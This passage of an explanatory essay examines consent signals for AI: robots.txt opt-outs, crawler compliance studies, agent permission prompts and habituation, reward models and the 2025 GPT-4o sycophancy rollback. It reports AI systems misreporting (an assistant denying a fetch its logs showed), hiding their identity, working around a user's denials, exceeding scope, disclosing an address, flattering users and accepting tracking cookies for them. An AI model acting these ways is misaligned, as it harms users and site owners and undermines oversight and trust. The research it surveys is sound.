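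A site's written terms of use can also conflict with its machine-readable signals. At the IETF's April meeting, one participant proposed that the terms should prevail. Others objected that the terms aren't negotiated, since the site alone writes them, and that courts in different countries would treat them differently. The August draft says only that preferences don't affect the applicable law.

### Whether a platform can reserve someone's rights

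Article 4(3) refers to reservations by rightholders, but the shopkeepers whose sites carry Shoptet's default refusal may never have seen it. Courts haven't decided whether such a default counts as a reservation. One could argue that it does, because the refusal is explicit, the law often lets one party act for another, and the shopkeeper signed up for Shoptet's service and can change the setting. Cloudflare's managed file, which customers switch on themselves, describes its refusals as express reservations of rights under Article 4.

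On the other side, a shopkeeper who doesn't know about a line in a file has hardly reserved any rights expressly. EU lawmakers also chose to allow mining unless rightholders object. If a few large platforms object on behalf of all their customers, mining will in practice need permission, even though no legislature has changed the rule.

In Kneschke's case, too, the refusal came from someone else, the photo agency. But he had supplied his pictures to the agency for licensing, and Shoptet has no comparable role in its customers' product descriptions.

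There is still a good practical reason to treat the defaults as valid. If they didn't count, developers could ignore every file that matched a platform's template, including those of shopkeepers who had seen the setting and were content with it. Apache's patch discarded real Do Not Track requests in much the same way.

### Silence in data protection law

The GDPR has the opposite rule for consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The law's preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a lottery website had not obtained valid consent to cookies by using a pre-ticked box. A company must also be able to prove that the person consented.

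| What happens | Copyright: mining under Article 4 | GDPR: consent |
|---|---|---|
| The person does nothing | Permitted | No consent |
| Someone else presets "yes" | Permitted, as with silence | No consent |
| Someone else presets "no" | Unsettled | No consent |
| Who has to act | The rightholder, to refuse | The company, to obtain consent |

Both laws can apply to the same photograph. Suppose Ruth's portfolio includes wedding pictures. She owns the copyright, but the pictures are also the couple's personal data. If nobody does anything, a developer can rely on the mining exception against Ruth but can't claim that the couple consented. If Ruth writes `train-ai=y`, she states her own preference, and the couple still haven't consented. The IETF's format has no standard field to record whose permission a line represents.

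The GDPR protects the couple less than its rule on silence suggests, because AI developers often rely on legitimate interests instead of consent. Those developers have to weigh the couple's interests against their own, which Article 4 doesn't require of someone mining Ruth's photographs. But the couple would again have to object, and they probably don't know that a developer has the pictures.

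## Do AI crawlers and assistants act on websites' signals?

Ruth's three lines, whatever their legal effect, keep her photographs out of new training data only if GPTBot reads the lines and OpenAI has built it to obey them. Outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's software, but a program that opens a page usually leaves an entry in the website's access log, so researchers can write rules for a site and see which programs break them.

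Kim and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of a robots.txt file and observed 130 self-identified bots over 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Bots that serve search marketing complied most, search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers were in between. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) note in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* that the same study also found that AI search crawlers rarely check the file.

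Part of the drop in compliance may come from bots that never read robots.txt. Such a bot will still seem to comply with a file that allows it almost everywhere, and will break a rule only when the rule forbids a page it would have fetched. Compliance with a lenient file is therefore weak evidence that a bot read it. The strict versions are a better guide to how crawlers would treat a refusal like Ruth's.

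### What the companies promise and what their assistants do

The sharpest disagreement is over user-triggered fetchers, which open pages for an assistant's user. OpenAI explains its exception for ChatGPT-User this way: "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." In December 2025, OpenAI removed wording from its documentation that had said robots.txt applied to ChatGPT-User, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

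Perplexity gives the same reason for its own exception, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports. Google also took this position in March 2026 when it listed a fetcher called Google-Agent, according to PPC Land. Anthropic makes no such exception for any of its three bots. The documentation of xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, doesn't address the question.

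Chen and colleagues compared some of these statements with the assistants' behaviour between September and November 2026. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites they ran. Each page contained a code nobody could guess, which proved that the assistant had read the page. Each address carried a tag for the company whose model they had asked, so they could trace a request to xAI even when its fetcher didn't identify itself.

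Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of the pages it opened. Chen and colleagues saw no such request from ChatGPT-User and none they could attribute to xAI. They conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt. This goes slightly beyond their evidence, because both websites in the study allowed every crawler, so the fetchers had no restriction to violate. OpenAI could also, in principle, use a copy of robots.txt that another of its crawlers had collected.

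Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* tested in July 2026 whether 12 AI assistants follow robots.txt. The site's staff gave each assistant two private addresses, one open and one that robots.txt disallowed, and asked for a summary of each page. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity stayed off the disallowed page, while the other nine opened it.

| Company | Stated policy for live fetchers | Requested robots.txt (Chen and colleagues) | Stayed off the disallowed page (Search Engine World) |
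|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The rules "may not apply" | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Obeys the file | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity | Generally ignores it | – | Yes |
| Google | Generally ignores it | – | No |
| xAI | None stated | None seen | No |

In Search Engine World's test, Perplexity did better than its policy promises, and ChatGPT obeyed robots.txt, a file that Chen and colleagues never saw it request. One test reached ChatGPT through a programming interface and the other through the chat app, and OpenAI may treat the two differently. Search Engine World also ran only one round on one site. But Liu and colleagues had already seen ChatGPT-User both obey robots.txt and visit without reading it, so a site owner who disallows ChatGPT-User can't rely on either result.

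### Refusals in publishers' logs

Tests on small websites can't show how AI bots behave on sites whose content AI companies badly want. The best-known figures for those sites come from TollBit, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells publishers a paywall for bots and sells AI companies licensed access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* put the share of AI bot requests that went against robots.txt at 3.3% in late 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* put the share at about 30% by the end of 2025, and at 42% for ChatGPT-User.

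Publishers could have produced much of this apparent collapse in compliance by refusing bots more often. Suppose a bot ignores robots.txt and visits 100 sites once each. TollBit's method gives a bypass rate of 3% if three of the sites refuse the bot and 30% if 30 do, though the bot's behavior is the same. A better measure would count only visits to sites that had refused. TollBit also records any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has said about its policy.

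The report on the first half of 2026 comes closer to that measure. In Europe, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had named them, and ChatGPT-User did so on the most sites. The European figure for all identified AI page fetchers was about 15%, but it is unclear from Search Engine Journal's summary whether this is a share of bots or of their visits.

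TollBit's comparison between continents is less reliable. According to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*, the median European site's refusals failed nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Only 456 of TollBit's 3,906 publishers were European, and they may not be representative. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome told Digiday that their data didn't show Europe's publishers receiving consistently more AI traffic, but neither gave figures on robots.txt.

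Few sites refuse the newer fetchers, which limits how many bypasses can be recorded. In TollBit's data, 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. Mehri and colleagues found that just 0.9% of their 569 startup sites refused user-triggered fetchers. PPC Land points out that a low count of bypasses may only mean that hardly any sites have written a rule for the bot.

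### Whether the assistant should follow the site or the user

The easiest way to defend OpenAI's exception is to compare the assistant to a browser. If a client opens Ruth's portfolio in Chrome, Chrome doesn't check robots.txt, and Ruth wouldn't expect it to. A client who asks an assistant to open the same page, perhaps because he is blind or doesn't read English, is making the same request with different software. The robots.txt standard partly supports this reading, since it sets rules for crawlers and, as Chen and colleagues note, doesn't mention visits that a user triggers.

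Sites also sometimes refuse access by mistake. *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, a message to an IETF mailing list, describes a block on public-domain material at the Library of Congress. The block didn't reflect the library's policy, and a deputy librarian tried and failed to have it removed. According to the message, technical staff often add a rule to deal with a temporary problem and then forget it. A reader has a fair complaint if an old robots.txt rule prevents her assistant from opening a public-domain text.

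For the site's owner, an assistant stops being like a browser once the page has arrived. A browser shows the client Ruth's pictures, name and prices, while an assistant passes the page to its own software and may show the client only one sentence about it. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent format, cites research on Google's search summaries. When a summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1%. When no summary appeared, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits. The figures are approximate because the researchers worked out who had seen a summary by running the searches again, and people who use assistants may behave differently. Even so, publishers who refuse because they want readers have evidence for their concern.

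AI companies also reuse pages fetched for one user to answer others. In every trial that Chen and colleagues completed, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used a page fetched for one account to answer a question from another. OpenAI reused its copy for about half an hour, and the other two for a day or more. Websites can send an instruction called Cache-Control to limit how long anyone reuses a copy, but the three companies mostly ignored it. Anthropic began following its strictest form, which forbids keeping a copy, on the test sites in mid-October, but didn't follow it consistently elsewhere. A user's request justifies using the page to answer that user much better than it justifies reusing the page for others. Anthropic's promise to obey robots.txt covers only fetching, so its users can also get answers from a copy fetched for someone else.

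Users also don't always ask for the pages an assistant fetches. One question can set off 10 to 40 fetches, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite. A client who pastes Ruth's web address into ChatGPT clearly wants her site, but if he asks for wedding photographers in Sacramento, he wants a few good names, and the assistant chooses to look at her site.

Whether the user or the assistant chose the page seems a better basis for a rule than whether a human started the process. When a user supplies the address, the assistant could open the page for that user alone, mention that the owner has refused AI access, and keep no copy. When the assistant picks the page, it could respect the refusal and go elsewhere, which would inconvenience the user little. The rule would be harder to apply where only a refused site has the answer. In that case, I think the assistant should give the user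 the link to read the page directly. This respects the owner's wish for human readers and adds only a click for most users, although it may be a greater burden for a blind user.

Cloudflare has started to decide by default which AI bots to block for its customers. *Your site, your rules*, its policy announcement from July 2026, separates bots that index for search, bots that train models, and agents acting for a user in real time. Since September 15, Cloudflare has blocked training bots and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains that are new to its network. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare reasons that an owner who places an advertisement on a page wants a person to see it. This is a guess about what owners want, though a sensible one for a newspaper. Unlike a line in robots.txt, the block works whether or not the bot's operator agrees with it, provided Cloudflare recognises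 the bot.

### Why bots open refused pages

When a crawler ignores robots.txt, the access log entry looks the same whether the company rejects the file on principle or has a fault in its software. Site owners who want to change the outcome need to know the cause.

Many programs never request robots.txt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, most of the crawlers behind third-party ChatGPT apps didn't, and their developers may not have thought of it. A company that hosts such apps could fix this for all of them by checking the file itself. Another of the crawlers tried to request the file but fetched it incorrectly because of a bug, which its developer could fix quickly if someone reported it.

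Site owners may also refuse a name that the company's crawler doesn't use. Meta documents a live fetcher called Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Liu and colleagues saw Meta's assistant use two other names, both of which Meta also used to collect training data. In Search Engine World's test, the assistant used a third, `meta-webindexer/1.1`. An owner who followed the documentation would have refused a name that the assistant didn't use in either case.

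When OpenAI, Google or Perplexity overrides robots.txt to fulfil a user's request, better software won't help, because the company has decided that the file doesn't apply to such requests. Only a change of policy, a contract, a law or a block at the server will stop it. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, is the clearest case of a company ignoring a refusal. It read Liu and colleagues' robots.txt file and collected the pages anyway. ByteDance did not cite a user's request as a reason, and a site can only block the crawler at its server.

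### Bots that give a false name

All of these counts depend on knowing who visited. A program identifies itself in a line called the user agent, which can contain any text. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xAI's fetcher identified itself as an ordinary browser on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. When the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies. In Search Engine World's test, Microsoft's Copilot used an outside scraping firm, whose request looked like Chrome on Linux. The user agent for Kimi, a Chinese assistant, listed a nonexistent version of Windows, NT 11.0.

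Ruth can't use robots.txt to refuse a visitor that doesn't give its name, because she has no name to write there. A study that searches server logs for the names of AI bots will also tend to miss companies that hide, and the 130 bots that Kim and colleagues observed all gave a name. In Search Engine World's test, four of the 12 assistants used an honest name. Three of those four obeyed robots.txt, and none of the other eight did.

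Measurements can also overstate how often bots disobey, because anyone can write "GPTBot" in a scraper's user agent. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the apparent disobedience of well-behaved bots to impostors, and TollBit's 42% for ChatGPT-User could include some too. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses its bots use, so a site owner can check a visitor against them, but Search Engine World found no such list from Anthropic. Cloudflare supports a stronger method in which a bot signs its requests cryptographically. Assistants' own accounts are not reliable evidence, since Perplexity told Search Engine World's testers that it couldn't open a page that the server's log showed it had just opened.

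### Refusing after the copy exists

Ruth's photographs had been online for years before she wrote her three lines, and robots.txt offers no way to ask for existing copies back. Liu and colleagues call this problem "No Take-Backs" in slides on their study.

The first sites to block GPTBot, after OpenAI published instructions for doing so, were too late to keep their content out of the models then in use. HKCERT's *Sites scramble to block ChatGPT web crawler after instructions emerge* pointed out that OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT and GPT-4 on data that ended in September 2021.

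A new refusal might still keep old copies out of the next model if the developer applies it to its stored data. Anthropic doesn't promise this, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't mention pages the company already holds. OpenAI also says that when a site allows both its search and training crawlers, it may use one crawl for both purposes. If the owner later refuses training but still allows search, OpenAI will have legitimate copies of her pages for search that it has to keep out of training, and she can't tell from her access log whether it does.

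Site owners have even less control over copies that other people hold. If Common Crawl saved Ruth's portfolio in 2022 and she blocks its crawler now, the crawler should stop coming, but her rule doesn't affect the saved pages or the copies that developers have downloaded since. A developer can train on them without visiting her website. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found cases in which models had memorised content from sites that restricted AI bots. This doesn't prove that a bot broke the rules, because the text could have come from an old archive or from another site that quoted it.

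The effect of a late refusal therefore depends on how much the site publishes afterwards. A newspaper that blocks training today protects everything it publishes from tomorrow, which may be most of what a developer would pay for. Ruth adds perhaps a dozen pictures a year, so her refusal protects very little. A refusal affects live answers sooner. OpenAI says a change to robots.txt takes about 24 hours to affect its search results. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether an assistant that obeys the file also stops answering from a stored copy.

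### The developers' own opt-out tools

The newest tool is the signal that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October 2026. Search Engine World gives its text, which uses the name of an imaginary crawler:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

On November 2, OpenAI still planned to support the signal in "the coming months", and it told site owners to keep their GPTBot rules until then. If Ruth had replaced her old lines with the new ones that day, she would have lost her opt-out with the only company that was honouring it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that each of the four companies has its own timetable. Companies can also still choose whether to follow the signal, as they can with preferences under the IETF's draft.

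In a 2024 position paper for a workshop on opt-outs from AI crawling, OpenAI called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators don't control the websites where their work appears, and other people quote, repost and remix it. To solve this, an opt-out would have to apply to the work wherever it appears, as Hutiri and colleagues' proposed registry would. The signal OpenAI has now agreed to is another robots.txt rule, so Ruth still can't use it for pictures on her clients' sites.

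## What do permission prompts and ratings tell an AI assistant about its user?

An AI assistant has to work out what its user wants as well as what websites allow. It can ask before it acts, collect ratings of its replies, and compare a request with the user's earlier choices. Developers build permission prompts mainly to prevent harm, but when Ruth presses "Allow" on the prompt about her client's reminder, she also shows something about what she wants. Her answer may determine whether the assistant takes later actions that she hasn't seen.

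### How much an approval says

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before every shell command it ran and every file it changed. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show that people had stopped reading. To test whether they had, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

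On these figures, people approve 97% of all commands and 86% of dangerous ones, so an approval does little to distinguish an action the user wants from one they would hate. People refuse dangerous commands over four times as often as commands overall. The comparison is rough, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than real users. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts.

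Still, the decline fits older research on habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repeated warnings. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same decision made for her in future.

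A careful reader can also approve something she doesn't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read her password file may object to that one step or to anything that requires her password, and a "Deny" button records both objections the same way.

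People answer differently when asked about the goal. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan may just be an easy way to ask for a revision, but the agent still learns more about what the user wants from that than from another approved command.

### How developers changed the prompts

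Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

In March 2026 Anthropic released *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A separate model reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. In the test with the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

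Auto mode also sets aside a user's own permission rules if they are broad enough to allow any code to run. Anthropic does this on the reasonable guess that the user wrote them to stop the prompts, not because she wanted every possible command to run.

This protects users better, but the agent learns little from it about their ordinary preferences. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others too. Nothing the agent did was forbidden or necessarily destructive. Salerno and colleagues report that Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often have to choose between tiring manual approval and automated decisions they can't inspect.

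### Rules written in advance

Users could instead tell an assistant what they want before it starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

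One group decided on every action, and another decided only on the ones a model had flagged. The last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Decided on everything | Model flagged actions | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
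| Unrequested actions that ran, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved more of the assistant's proposals than people who decided on everything. Those who chose "never" for a category don't count in their group's approval rate, which raises it somewhat, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. For spending, 31 of the 35 rule writers chose "ask", and 19 of those 31 bought the lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 people who decided on everything. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful.

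Yan distinguishes a preference from a commitment. A user who chooses "ask" shows the assistant that she would like to decide, but not what she will decide. For private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked only actions they hadn't requested, but they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

People sometimes want an action they didn't request. Of the people who decided on everything, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and many may have been grateful for it. In that group, outcomes matched the preferences people had stated a few minutes earlier only about 75% of the time. The purchases were imaginary, so people may be more careful with real money.

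### One approval for many acts

Personal agents request much broader permission before they start. OpenAI's Dots are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations. Meta's Muse can shop, send email and plan trips, as Bell (2026) reports in *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Both do much of their work through accounts the user connects. To connect an account to ChatGPT, the user signs in, reviews the services and permissions requested, and authorises them, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. Some providers let the user add related services while connecting.

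A separate setting controls how often ChatGPT then asks for permission. The options range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and OpenAI offers the latter only for some individual apps or accounts.

On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers and let the Dots sign in to websites with users' saved logins (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). The user approves the login once, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or she clears its cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). If Ruth approves a login so that her Dot can check one delivery, the Dot can also use the account for other errands during that session, though a sensitive action may still bring up a prompt.

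Consent given on the connection screen is weak evidence of what the user wants done later, because an agent chooses the data it needs during the task and no list written beforehand can describe that data. According to OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ*, eligible information from a connected Gmail account may also help personalise ChatGPT if the user has its memory feature on. Someone who connected her inbox to send one reminder may not have considered that.

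The same difficulty arises when an agent shares information. Michael and Roesner cite a news report that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. A seller might let an agent use his address to print a shipping label without wanting strangers to have it.

Instead of connecting their whole inbox, Muse users can set up a dedicated email address for the agent and forward selected messages to it (Bell, 2026, *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*). A forwarded message is much better evidence of what the user wants than a connected inbox, because the user chose that message for the agent to read.

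### How ratings become a training target

Prompts mostly affect what an assistant does for one user, while ratings can change the model that everyone uses. A developer may ask people which of two replies they prefer, or collect the thumbs up and thumbs down that users give to single replies. It can then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each reply a score that predicts these judgements. For comparisons, the usual formula is:

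```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
```

A reward model gives each reply a score, r. If 70 people in 100 prefer reply A to reply B, the model should learn to score A about 0.85 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. For thumbs ratings, the score can be the predicted chance of a thumbs up. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

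Farronato and colleagues used the same kind of formula to model choices on cookie banners, and it has the same limitation here. The score reflects whatever made people choose a reply, whether that was accuracy, length or flattery. It also ranks only the replies on offer. If both repeat a user's mistake, her choice doesn't show whether she would have liked a correction.

In ChatGPT, a thumbs up can override a training opt-out, so a user who only meant that the answer was good may also be giving permission for training.

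### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

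Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback counts half as much as the main signal, the honest reply scores higher overall, 1.25 to 1.15. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.6 to 1.5, and training pushes the model towards flattery although no individual score has changed.

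Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. In a statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it later called siding with the users the wrong decision.

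The case doesn't prove that ratings alone caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought the model's memory of past chats had sometimes made the sycophancy worse. User feedback also helped the company notice the problem after the release. People were plausibly judging different things. Someone may enjoy hearing that her business idea is brilliant and give that reply a thumbs up. She probably doesn't want an assistant that says so about every idea, but ratings of single replies don't record that preference.

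OpenAI has since said that it will let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when tests with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### Predicting the user's answer

If people answer prompts carelessly, an assistant could instead predict their answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 200 US adults to imagine training a future assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants said whether the assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number, with a tool such as a travel booking service. They could choose to share or refuse, either always or just this once.

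A model then predicted each person's choices from their earlier answers and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. With no record of a person's choices, it was right 66.9% of the time, and one to four earlier answers improved that by 10.8%.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. For every tool in the study, participants agreed to share necessary data at least 73% of the time, so a program that always guessed "share" would also have been right in most of those cases. Participants also agreed to share data 78% of the time when they wrongly thought a tool needed it, so a model that predicts their choices perfectly will overshare as well.

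Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to write a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decide whether various apps could use their camera, location, contacts and so on. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched people's individual decisions 66% of the time without the statements and 70% with them. Agreement rose by more than 50 percentage points for some people and fell by as much as 33 for others.

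About half of the participants wrote their statements with a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions, and the rest filled in a form, so the four-point gain already includes the effect of some clarifying questions. But those questions were about general attitudes, which also predicted people's choices poorly in the banner experiment. Wu and colleagues' model learned from choices in similar situations, which may be why it gained more, though the two studies differ too much to compare directly.

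People's first answers may also be a poor standard for judging a prediction. Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the model's decision and reasons in cases where it had disagreed with them. Participants then sided with the model 49% of the time and against it 42%. The model's reasons may have been persuasive, but participants who had first allowed access accepted a stricter decision 60% of the time, while those who had first refused accepted a looser one only 27% of the time. This suggests that many of the original approvals were careless.

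A correct prediction can still be unwelcome. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), some users were uncomfortable because a model inferred something false about them, and others because it inferred something true that they wanted to hide. An assistant avoids this by asking, as long as the question doesn't reveal its guess.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth its cost when the answer could change what the assistant does and a mistake would be expensive. If the assistant would otherwise go ahead, the gain from asking is roughly:

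```
gain = p × q × L − c
```

Here p is the chance that the user objects, L is her loss from a mistake, q is the chance that she notices and refuses when asked, and c is the burden of interrupting her. The table uses invented values for p and L, and its last two columns use the refusal rates from Anthropic's test. None of the figures subtracts c.

| Action | Chance she objects | Cost of a mistake | Value of asking if she reads carefully | If she catches 17% | If she catches 5% |
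|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her calendar | 1% | $5 | $0.05 | $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| Send a client a reminder | 5% | $40 | $2.00 | $0.34 | $0.10 |
| Delete a folder with no backup | 10% | $500 | $50.00 | $8.50 | $2.50 |

If an interruption costs 20 cents of her time, the assistant should never ask about the calendar and should always ask about the folder. It should ask about the reminder early in the day but not after 50 other prompts. Each question also makes her less attentive to the next one, which the formula doesn't account for, so unnecessary questions about the calendar make the question about the folder less useful. The assistant also doesn't need to ask when it is nearly certain that she would refuse, because it can skip the action.

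Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming once at the end, since one early error can spoil everything after it. An assistant could also combine prediction with questions, acting on confident predictions when mistakes would do little harm and asking when it is unsure or the damage would be permanent.

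### Answering a cookie banner for the user

Web-browsing agents now encounter the consent banners that their users would have clicked through. *Machine-Readable Ads*, a 2025 test of web agents and advertisements, showed three banner designs to agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten times each. Every banner had "Accept All" on its first screen, but the option to refuse appeared only after another click.

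| Banner | GPT-4o accepted | Claude accepted | Gemini accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer that could be ignored | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Box with alarming, contradictory claims | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

None of the agents opened the detailed settings. With the footer, the answer depended entirely on which model the user had. These models are old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

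Other researchers have treated the banner as an obstacle. *BrowserArena* (2025) gave agents 80 tasks on the BBC's website and recorded whether they noticed and closed the privacy banner. This measure doesn't distinguish accepting from refusing. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) describes an agent built to look for violations of consent law. The agent clears banners by clicking "Reject All", "Deny All", "Accept All" or any other button that dismisses them.

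A website receives the same signal whether an agent or a person clicks. If Ruth asks her agent for the price of a flight and it accepts tracking on six sites, six companies record a consent that she didn't give and may never hear about. That wouldn't meet the GDPR's test for valid consent. A Dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, so the cookies wouldn't reach Ruth's laptop, but a site where the Dot is signed in to her account could still connect the visit to her.

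Agents could also answer banners better than people do, because the extra click that stops many people from refusing takes an agent almost no effort. If Ruth told her agent once to refuse tracking wherever it could, its clicks would reflect her preference more reliably than her own hurried ones. Without such an instruction, its clicks reflect the model's habits or its developer's choices.

### Whether preferences are the right target

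Better prompts, ratings and predictions would bring an assistant closer to its user's preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this goal is incomplete. In their view, a preference ranks options but leaves out the values behind the ranking. A user may choose one draft of an email over another because it is kinder, more honest or shorter, and the choice alone doesn't reveal which. Some values may also not fit on a single scale, as a reward score requires. And requiring an agent to satisfy preferences consistently doesn't determine which preferences it ought to satisfy.

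"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. The GPT-4o case partly supports this proposal, because OpenAI's written principles already discouraged sycophancy, and following them would have stopped an update that users' ratings favoured.

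A defender of preferences can reply that OpenAI measured the wrong ones. Most users would presumably prefer an honest assistant if asked to reflect, so better measurement would lead to the same result. The people who negotiate standards will also bring their own preferences to them. And no standard for good assistants can determine whether Ruth wants her reminder sent tonight or tomorrow.

The reply is convincing about the reminder but less so about reflection, because someone still has to decide how much reflection and information a preference needs before it counts. The reply also leaves out people other than the user. When Ruth connects her inbox, the agent can read what her clients wrote to her. Her clients haven't seen the connection screen, and her approvals and ratings can't show what they would want.

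## What would tell AI developers more about people's preferences?

Companies, researchers and lawyers have suggested ways to get better evidence of people's wishes than a hurried click or an unchanged default setting, or to rely less on consent. Each suggestion helps with only some of the four ways a signal can fail.

| Proposal | No settled preference | Interface shapes the answer | Someone else sets the signal | Recipient ignores it |
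|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral design | No help | Helps | No help | No help |
| One well-timed question | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps if it reaches the right person | No help |
| Defaults chosen from evidence | Helps a little | Measures the effect | No help | No help |
| Software that answers for people | No help | Helps | Can make it worse | No help |
| Collective decisions | Helps a little | Helps | Helps if members choose the body | Helps a little, through contracts |
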